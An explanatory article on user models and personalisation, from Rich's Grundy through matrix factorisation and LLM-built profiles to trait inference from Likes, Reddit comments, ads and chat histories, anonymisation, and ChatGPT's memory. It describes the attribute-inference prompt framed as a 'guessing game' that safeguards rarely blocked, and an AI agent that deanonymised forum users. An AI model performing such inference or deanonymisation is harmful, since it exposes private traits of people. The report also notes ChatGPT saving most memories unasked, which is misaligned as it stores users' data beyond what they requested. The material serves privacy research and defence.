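# User models and personalisation in AI systems: privacy, consent, bias and narrowed choice

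## What a user model is and how one is built

A user model is a representation of a person that a computer system stores or computes to adapt to that person. Streaming services use user models to arrange a home page, advertising networks to pick an advertisement, and AI assistants to tailor an answer. Personalisation is changing what a system shows, says or charges according to its user model. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the research to the late 1970s. It spread to online shops at the end of the 1990s, and since the later 2010s it has relied almost entirely on neural networks.

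The data behind a user model come in three sorts. Stated data are what the person tells the system, such as a date of birth or a star rating. Observed data are what the system records while the person uses it, such as clicks, purchases, minutes watched and location. Inferred data are facts or guesses that the system derives from other data. If someone buys nappies every week, the shop observes the purchases and may infer, without being told, that the buyer has a baby. It could be wrong, because the nappies could be for a sister's household. People can check what they stated and can roughly guess what a company observes, but they seldom see what it inferred. Most disputes about user models concern inferred traits. A trait is a fact about a person, such as age, income, health or politics (many papers use the term "attribute").

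### Stereotypes

Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. A new user typed a name and a few words of self-description. Each word Grundy recognised triggered one or more stereotypes, which were bundles of predictions that Rich had written in advance. The "sports person" stereotype predicted a taste for thrills of 5 on a scale from −5 to 5 and a taste for romance of −5. Each prediction had a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Where two stereotypes disagreed on a numerical scale, Grundy took an average weighted by those ratings and lowered the confidence rating of the result. It also recorded which stereotypes had produced each entry in the user model, so that it could trace a mistake to its source.

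In Rich's sample conversation, a man gives his name as John Greene and describes himself in a dozen or so words, including "humorous", "jewish" and "eccentric", and Grundy infers the rest of its user model from these. The name "John" activates its stereotype of a man, which predicts a high tolerance for violence and little interest in romance. Grundy infers liberal politics and an interest in religious questions from "jewish", and it offers him a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turns the book down, Grundy goes through its reasons for the choice, starting with the least certain, until he answers that the relationship of man to God does not interest him. It then corrects that entry.

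Rich preferred inference to a long questionnaire because people find questionnaires annoying and psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably. She tested Grundy with 23 users. When it used its model, they thought 102 of 141 suggestions looked good (72%), against 54 of 114 (47%) when it suggested books at random. The comparison favours the model a little because, in the random condition, Grundy also picked at random which features of the book to mention. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better descriptions rather than better choices of book. Grundy could also adjust its stereotypes with experience. The one for men initially predicted a strong taste for speed and suspense, but both values fell considerably after a number of men, most of them intellectuals, had used the program.

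### Collaborative filtering

A stereotype will contain the prejudices of the person who writes it. Collaborative filtering avoids this problem because nobody has to write a description of users. An early example is *GroupLens*, a system for recommending articles on internet discussion boards. Readers rated what they read, and servers predicted their scores for other articles on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The user model is a row of ratings. According to *GroupLens* (1994), readers could rate under pseudonyms without making the predictions any worse. Ratings given under a pseudonym still reveal the reader's pattern of tastes.

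The simplest version compares people's tastes. If Joe liked three films, the system finds other people who liked the same three and recommends whatever else they liked. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) rates this family of methods as generally more accurate than matching people to hand-written product descriptions. Its weakness is the "cold start", because the system has no data on a new user or a new product. One remedy is to collect more than ratings. The paper distinguishes explicit feedback, such as stars and thumbs, from implicit feedback, which includes purchases, browsing history, search patterns and mouse movements. Companies can collect implicit feedback whether or not a person wants to give an opinion, which is why it appeals to them and worries privacy advocates.

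### Learned embeddings

Matrix factorisation, the method that Koren and his co-authors explain, replaces the row of ratings with something much more compact. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, nearly all of it blank because nobody has rated more than a small share of the films. The method gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, *p*, and each item *i* a list of the same length, *q*. Typical lengths run from 20 to 100. Such a list is an embedding: a set of numbers that stands for a user or an item, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

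predicted rating = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … 

The numbers have to come from somewhere, and they come from correcting errors. The system takes a rating it already has, predicts it from the current lists, and subtracts the prediction from the true value to get an error *e*. It then nudges both lists in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new *p* = *p* + γ(*e* × *q* − λ*p*)

new *q* = *q* + γ(*e* × *p* − λ*q*)

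Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and λ pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero so that the system does not just memorise the few ratings it has. The procedure loops over all the known ratings many times.

For example, suppose the user's list is (1.0, 0.5) and the item's is (0.8, −0.4), and leave out λ. The prediction is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6. If the person watches the film to the end, which the system records as 1, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the user's list moves by 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.8, −0.4) = (0.032, −0.016) and becomes (1.032, 0.484). If the item's list stays the same, the new prediction is 0.8256 − 0.1936, or about 0.63, so the user's list now matches this sort of film slightly better. In the full procedure the item's list also moves, to (0.84, −0.38), so one person's viewing slightly changes the film's prediction for every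 other user.

Practical systems also correct for generous and harsh raters. In an example from Koren and his co-authors, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than other people, so the first estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The lists then only have to cover what is peculiar to Joe's taste.

The coordinates are whatever numbers predict ratings best, and no one labels any of them "gender" or "income". Yet a coordinate may closely track such a trait if people who differ in the trait also differ in what they choose. When Koren and his co-authors factorised the ratings that Netflix had released for a public competition, the most important coordinate had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. They worked this out afterwards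 from the films' positions. A coordinate could track income in the same way. A trait can also be spread over several coordinates, where nobody reading the list would notice it.

Later systems often do without a permanent list for each user. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 titles with a network that processes a person's viewing history in sequence and computes their current preferences. The company can recompute this taste profile for as long as it keeps the history, so deleting the profile alone would accomplish very little.

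Embeddings can also reveal private information to outsiders. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier findings that recommenders' user embeddings can leak private traits, and adds that exposed item embeddings can reveal which items they represent, which can help re-identify users. Sometimes traits can be inferred from the recommendations alone. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports doing this on a standard set of film ratings, with up to 76% accuracy for gender and up to 47% for age group, out of seven groups. The gender result may be less impressive than it sounds, because in an unbalanced data set, always guessing the majority gender would also be right more than half the time.

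### Profiles written in sentences

Language models brought back something that Grundy had and embeddings had lost, a user model that a person can read. The profile is a set of sentences: this user is a vegetarian, this user has a deadline on Friday. The memories that ChatGPT stores about its users are the most familiar case, memory here meaning notes or summaries that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and reads in later ones. (A language model can also represent traits of the user in its internal numbers without writing anything down.)

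*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a user model from activity on a person's computer, without needing any conversation. It takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and one model turns the screenshots into a text account of what happened. A language model then writes propositions about the person, each with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it, the observations that support it and an estimate of how quickly it will become out of date. For example, when an invitation appears on the screen, the system records "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and guesses, with a confidence of 0.4, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

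When the system generates a new proposition, it searches for older ones on the same subject and rewrites them in the light of the new evidence. In one of the paper's examples, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" had a confidence of 6 out of 10. Then the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system merged the two observations into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. Rich's user profiles also consisted of an attribute, a value, a rating and a justification, but she had to decide beforehand which attributes could exist.

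An assistant called Gumbo uses this profile to offer help unasked. It interrupts only when the expected value of doing so is greater than that of staying silent. Let *P* be the probability that the person will value a suggestion, *B* the benefit if they do, *F* the harm of a useless interruption and *M* the harm of withholding something useful. Interrupting has an expected value of *PB* − (1 − *P*)*F*, and silence has −*PM*, so the assistant should speak when *P* is greater than *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*). If *B* is 4, *F* is 5 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 50%. A language model estimates all four quantities from the profile, so a mistaken profile can distort both what the assistant offers and when it interrupts.

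Shaikh and colleagues first tested the profile on email. Eighteen people each gave it their last 200 messages and judged a sample of its propositions. They marked 76% as correct, including every one with the top confidence score. Versions of the system without the searching or rewriting were right about equally often (73% and 74%), but these steps made people prefer the propositions and improved the confidence scores. Confidence scores are usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth, where 0 is perfect. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without search 0.36. In the second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days, and 79% of the sampled propositions were correct, with a Brier score of 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call both results calibrated. That seems generous for the second, since putting 50% on every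 proposition would score 0.25. The errors came mostly from underconfidence, with true propositions marked as doubtful, which the researchers regard as the safer fault.

The participants in Gumbo's five-day test were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said he would never have installed it otherwise. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Its accuracy often unsettled people. One proposition that participants marked as correct was "P4 is unhappy with their job."

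Two successors appeared in 2026. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, to predict what each person would do next. An AI judge rated 17% of the predicted sequences as good matches for the person's actions, and 26% when the model was highly confident. These rates are modest, but there are thousands of possible next actions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes the other successor, Coco, a desktop assistant that is built on the propositions of the 2025 system and also learns from how people respond to it. When ten people used Coco for a week, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day. Over the week, its score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.20 to 0.52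 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why people want it

The most obvious reason to personalise is that there is too much to choose from. Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, too many for anyone to look through. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that viewers would watch 12% less if the service ranked titles by popularity alone, and 4% less if it went back to matrix factorisation. Variety would fall too. These estimates come from simulations, and all but one of the researchers worked for Netflix, but they checked the underlying model against a randomised experiment and it matched reasonably well. More viewing certainly benefits Netflix, but the researchers decline to say how much better off viewers are.

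User models make assistants attractive because users don't have to explain their circumstances. Gumbo gave one of its five testers a plan for a house move that accounted for the budget, the date and the roommate, though the tester hadn't typed any of these into a prompt. Two of the five asked to keep the system after the study. Some participants who were initially worried about privacy later offered it more data because they could see that this improved it.

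### Terms for the arguments that follow

A feedback loop is the cycle in which a system's output shapes the behaviour that the system then learns from. The worked example above treated a finished film as evidence of taste. But Zielnicki and colleagues found that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that he or she watches it, so part of that evidence is an effect of the recommendation. *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020) describes simulations by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt in which training on such data made users' behaviour more alike. A feedback loop can also lead an assistant to stop making suggestions. If it learns only from accepted and rejected suggestions, it can avoid all rejection by suggesting nothing, and then it has no new data to learn from. Shao and colleagues anticipated this and had Coco search its records for moments when the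 user had been stuck and it had made no suggestion.

Consent is a person's agreement to a use of data, given freely and with an understanding of that use. Shao and colleagues call for systems like Coco to get consent that is explicit, informed and revocable, and to disclose clearly what they observe, what they retain and what they do with the results. Informed consent is difficult because a person can agree to share 200 emails without any idea of what a language model will infer from them. It is also difficult for people to stay aware of a system over time. Two of the five people who tested Gumbo sometimes forgot that it was running.

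Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. It works best when the purpose is narrow. A weather app, for example, needs a rough location but not a contact list. The rule excludes much less data from a general user model, which has no narrow purpose, because almost anything on a screen might be relevant to some future request. Limiting where the data go partly addresses this problem. In the Coco study, the screen recordings stayed on each participant's own machine, and the researchers collected only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests for help.

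Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information is passed. When a patient tells a doctor in confidence about her own depression, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the diagnosis is the type of information, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. If the doctor's office passes the same fact to her employer, the flow violates the norm. Shaikh and colleagues built a filter on this theory. It checks what type of data each observation contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then blocks what the user would not want recorded, such as bank passwords. In the email test, participants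 still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violations, some because they named friends. During the five-day test, the filter let through a sensitive topic because the participant had discussed it with other people. Under Nissenbaum's theory, this is a mistake about the recipient, because telling a friend something is different from telling a machine that keeps notes.

A proxy is an innocuous variable that correlates with a protected trait and can stand in for it. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied proxies for gender in Spotify's podcast recommender. They trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the embeddings of 19,000 users, half of them women. The classifier was right 99% of the time when the recommender had used gender as an input, and still about 82% of the time after they retrained the recommender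 without it. Listening habits still revealed gender, since true-crime podcasts have a mostly female audience and sports podcasts a mostly male one. Removing a trait from the input data therefore does not remove it from the model. The study measured the embeddings, not the final lists of recommendations, so it does not show whether the trait affects what people are offered.

A disparity is a measured difference in outcome or quality between groups of users. Measuring a disparity does not identify its cause, which may be a proxy, a shortage of data about the smaller group, or a real difference in what people want. An average can also hide a disparity. Shao and colleagues tested Coco on four simulated types of user, and one version averaged 0.48 but scored 0.81 for the type that likes frequent help and 0.21 for a more reserved type.

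## Predicting private traits from Facebook Likes and from ordinary writing

Podcast choices can reveal gender, and other everyday choices reveal more sensitive traits. The best-known demonstration used Facebook Likes, which people click to show approval of a band, a brand or a page. Likes were public by default at the time. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used them to predict sexual orientation, ethnicity, politics, religion, personality, intelligence and drug use.

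### The Facebook Likes study

The data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who used myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell owned. They shared their profiles and Likes, and many also took psychological tests or answered surveys. The researchers knew the gender of 57,505 volunteers but had intelligence scores for only 1,350. They judged ethnicity from profile pictures. They took sexual orientation from the profile field "Interested in" and counted a man as gay if he listed only men, as 4.3% of the men did.

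Kosinski and colleagues began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. They compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a relative of the matrix factorisation used in recommenders, which replaced each row with 100 numbers (or 30, for some traits that they knew for fewer people). These numbers summarise which Likes tend to go together. A regression then worked out how much weight to give each one:

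predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here the *C*s are the user's 100 numbers, and α and the βs are the values that fit the known ages best. For traits with two possible values, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. To test the method, the researchers split the users into ten groups, fitted the regression on nine and predicted the traits of users in the tenth. They repeated this until they had made predictions for every group.

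| Trait with two values | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes or drugs | 65–73% |
| Parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 60% |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen gay man as more likely to be gay than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would give 50%. The paper describes its result as telling gay and straight men apart "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread as 88% of men getting the right label. Comparing two men is easier than labelling one, because exactly one of the pair is always gay.

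For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the other personality traits and satisfaction with life. The intelligence predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores. The correlation for openness was almost as high as the correlation between two attempts at the personality test by the same person (0.50), but the test had only 20 questions for five traits and was not very reliable.

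Few of the predictive Likes were obviously related to the traits they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular items that were each slightly informative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, despite having no apparent connection to it. People therefore can't hide a trait by avoiding the pages that mention it. Even one randomly chosen Like improved the predictions a little, and each additional Like improved them by less.

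The study's model was trained on men who had told Facebook that they were interested in men. It is unknown whether it would work as well on men who keep this secret, for whom the stakes are highest. Some of them may have been labelled "straight" in the data.

### What a good score means for one person

A classifier with a good score can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people (5%) have a trait, and a classifier is right 80% of the time, both for people who have the trait and for people who don't. It flags 400 of the 500, but it also flags 1,900 (20%) of the other 9,500. Only 400 (17%) of the 2,300 people it flags have the trait.

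These numbers are close to those of the Likes study, where about 4% of the men were gay by the study's definition. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of the same width, the study's AUC of 88% allows a cut-off that classifies about 80% of each group correctly. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer straight men but miss more gay ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a classifier, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 95% of the people in the example.

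How much the errors matter depends on how the flag is used. Flagged people are more than three times as likely as the average person to have the trait, and an advertiser can make money from that. But anyone who treats the flag as a fact about one person, such as an employer or a suspicious relative, will be wrong five times out of six.

Wrong inferences also do harm. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then sent them offers. In a family that does not accept pregnancy outside marriage, vouchers for maternity clothes could put an unmarried woman in danger whether or not she was pregnant. The experts in *Health Policy and Privacy Challenges Associated With Digital Technology* give a similar example, in which a phone's location record shows a visit to a clinic that offers abortions and may wrongly suggest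 that the owner had one. They add that people have little power to correct such records. A company that keeps such guesses may be holding special-category data under EU law, even though nobody supplied the information.

### Guessing from Reddit comments

The Likes study needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Language models removed this requirement because they have learned from their training text how writing tends to vary with a person's location, age and job. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

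Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled the profiles themselves for eight traits. They asked nine language models to guess the traits from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was right about sex in 98% of cases, place of birth in 93%, relationship status in 92%, location in 86%, age in 78%, occupation in 72%, education in 68% and income in 63%. Larger models did better, with the smallest version of Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%. The researchers estimate that using a model costs 1/100 as much as using human labellers and takes 1/240 of the time.

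The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human labellers, whose judgements the Reddit users never confirmed. It covers only the traits that a labeller felt quite certain about, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160, so it does not mean that GPT-4 could work out 85% of the traits of any Reddit user. The agreement is still impressive, because the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, and GPT-4 could do neither.

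The attack takes almost no skill. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reprints an adapted version of the prompt, in which the attacker tells the model that it is an expert investigator, proposes "a guessing game" and asks for three guesses. In 2023, companies' safeguards rarely stopped it. Google's models refused most often, about 11% of the time, and OpenAI's and Meta's never did.

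### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have more reliable records of users' true traits. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames, and removed comments that stated these facts outright. The method of Staab and colleagues, run with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 92% of the time. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, which makes the task easier. The same method scored 89% on invented users with all eight traits. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple classifiers often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country of origin, although the results varied a lot between Reddit forums.

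Conversations with chatbots give a model more evidence about a person's traits than public comments do. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 240 people seeking support, with profiles from a national health survey and instructions to keep personal information private. Another model then read the conversations and tried to recover 21 traits. It could recover 33 to 41% of each profile, and where it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Some of this exposure is unavoidable when the subject is the user's distress. Simulated users may also reveal clues more regularly than real ones, though the study found about as much disclosure overall in real counselling transcripts.

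In a small study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) had 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan ask GPT-5.2 for a profile based on their conversations. The users gave about 72% of the inferences one of the top two marks for correctness. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to guess gender for six of the 15 but never declined to guess personality or values. Those guesses may inflate the score, because a vague description of one's personality is easy to agree with.

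Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted the general user model from the screenshot study to ChatGPT histories and showed 18 people a total of 215 inferences about themselves. The participants rated 77% as accurate and were mostly curious, and one compared the result to a journal. They were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones. In one error, the system took a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into a chat as a description of the participant. Average comfort with the inferences being used was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company and 2.58 for advertisers. ChatGPT already keeps some personal facts in its memory.

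### What advertisements reveal about the people who see them

Unlike Likes and comments, which people choose to publish, advertisements are chosen for them by a system that tries to show each person what he or she will respond to. The advertisements a person sees therefore carry information about that person. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, analysed about 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. A browser plugin recorded the advertisements, and the volunteers answered questions about themselves.

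Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement in words, then listed clues from the descriptions, one browsing session at a time. Finally, it used all of a person's clues to predict six traits. Chen and colleagues compared these predictions with random draws from the Australian census. The last column below adds a tougher comparison, calculated from the make-up of the sample. It shows how often someone would be right by always giving the most common answer among the volunteers.

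| Trait | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Random draw from the census | Most common answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 8% | 16% |

The advertisements clearly reveal age and, to some extent, gender. The average guess for age was less than one bracket off. For education, employment and party, the model was only a little better than guessing the most common category for everyone, and for income it was worse. The volunteers were unusual, with 35% supporting the Greens and 3% the Liberals, so a model that leans towards left-wing parties would seem better at inferring party than it is. However, an outsider would not know which categories were most common in the group, and the model did identify some people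 in the less common ones, which that method cannot do.

Newer models infer some traits more accurately. On a sample of 100 single sessions, GPT-5 guessed gender correctly 76% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60%. Six human judges averaged 74%. For employment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% and the humans 38%, though the humans looked at the pictures while the models read descriptions of them.

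Working from one session at a time, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in 59% of the study's 63,864 sessions and the age bracket right in 20%. The Australian consumer group CHOICE therefore overstated the findings when it warned, under the headline *The ads you see reveal a lot about you*, that AI can build "convincing profiles" after a short period of browsing. But the attack that worries the researchers is realistic, because many browser extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, need permission to read web pages. A dishonest one could collect the advertisements without attracting attention. Chen advised CHOICE's readers to install fewer extensions and limit their permissions, but added that users can't solve the problem alone because they can't easily opt out of advertising.

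### Why deleting names is not enough

The usual way to make text anonymous is to delete names, places, dates and numbers. Staab and colleagues did this to their Reddit comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft, then gave the result to GPT-4 again. Its accuracy for location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it could detect. Deletion worked best when the comments had stated the trait openly. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the traits that human labellers had found easiest to spot, but by only 8 for the hardest. A phrase such as "hook turn" stays in the text because it isn't a name, a place or a number.

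In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took a stricter approach with the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used the language model Llama 3.3 to find messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. Then they asked the same model to guess each person's age, gender and country from the rest. It guessed the country correctly for 95% of the Indians and 81% of the Brazilians. When it got gender or country right, it usually needed only the first 5% of the person's history.

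The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, because it associated questions about software or finance with men. It associated fluent English and technical skill with Americans and Britons, so it identified only 53% of the Pakistanis correctly. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Rich had to write Grundy's stereotypes by hand, whereas this model learned its stereotypes from its training text. Deleting personal statements can make the guesses less accurate for people who don't fit the stereotypes, because it removes the evidence that would have corrected them.

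Guessed traits can also be combined to identify a person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names, usernames and links, and gave a summary of each person to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so the researchers expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to find. But the agent also appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details.

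### Rewriting text with language models

Deletion tools can't detect what a reader could infer, so a natural remedy is to have a language model make those inferences. In adversarial anonymisation, one model guesses the writer's traits from a text, a second rewrites whatever revealed them, and the process repeats. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes this method, which Staab and colleagues developed after their Reddit study, as the prevailing one. It can handle clues that older tools often miss, according to *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), because those tools look for names and fixed patterns. For example, it could change the commuter's "hook turn" to "a chance to turn", and the complaint would still make sense.

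The rewriting may not have to be extensive. Khan and colleagues traced each guess about their Reddit users to the posts behind it, which typically made up about 3% of a person's history. Removing those posts worsened the guesses much more than removing the same number at random. But GPT-4o guessed correctly only 52% of the time from those posts alone, compared with 85% for the system that had the whole history, so the other posts must also contain clues.

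Every rewrite loses some meaning. Someone who asks for a good dentist nearby can't hide the city and still get a useful answer. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) concludes that no single strategy suits all texts, and its method lets the user specify how much privacy and usefulness a task requires. Sending a private text to a company's model to anonymise it discloses the text to that company. A small model on the user's own computer avoids this, but according to *Look Twice before You Leap*, small models tend to ruin the text. *GRASP* (2026) addresses this problem by training one model to rewrite the text, guess the writer's traits, and judge whether the meaning has survived.

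Rewriting also lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, an older technique that adds carefully measured random noise to data. A rewritten text has only been shown to defeat the model it was tested against, and anyone who keeps a copy can try again with a better model.

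## What ChatGPT's memory stores about its users

Anyone who obtains a chat history can guess the user's private traits from it. ChatGPT also stores conclusions it draws from conversations and uses them in later answers.

### How the memory works

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user can ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. If a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, ChatGPT can later suggest a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card.

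In this first version, the language model could call a tool named "bio", which added, changed or deleted entries in a list. When a message contained something that seemed useful for the future, the model sent the tool a short sentence about the user. OpenAI calls these entries saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes two weaknesses: ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue, and they went out of date.

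In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that collects whatever seems relevant from past chats. A much more capable version followed on 4 June 2026. It keeps a general summary of the user and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy on questions where time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

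ChatGPT also draws personal data from more sources than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, mentions past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 describe connections to calendars, health records and, in the United States, bank accounts. A chat can therefore contain far more personal data than the user typed.

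### What deletion does and does not erase

The same fact can be in a chat, a saved memory, the summary and a file at once, and each has its own controls.

| What the user does | What stops or disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | The entry, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the fact in past chats |
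| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Most references to the fact in later answers | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turns off the use of chat history | Information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Turns off memory | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, which ChatGPT can use again if the user turns memory back on |

To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and every other copy. Preventing a memory is easier, because a temporary chat doesn't create or update memories. Even when memory is off, OpenAI makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

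The controls also show less than ChatGPT can use. The summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources that may appear under an answer can be incomplete. A user who checks the summary may therefore miss stored information they would object to.

### What 65 people's memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the saved memories of ChatGPT users. Eighty regular users, mostly men from the United States and western Europe, donated copies of their data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to obtain from companies that hold it. The researchers searched these files for the message that the bio tool returns when it changes the list. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 people, about 32 each, and traced every entry to the user's message just before it.

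Only 84 of those messages (4%) contained a request to remember or forget something, so ChatGPT wrote the other 96% of entries without a detected request. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's main help page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT saves useful context.

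Dash and colleagues detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The words they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would have written about 80% of the entries without being asked.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, most often about health. One Italian entry recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. Among the participants, 35% had at least one health entry.

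These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. This disagreement matters most for rare categories, where a few wrong labels can change the total considerably. The 28% figure probably understates how many entries are legally personal data, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person and every entry belongs to somebody's account.

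GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, and its labels for this category matched the human labellers' 93% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Others were more intimate, such as "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

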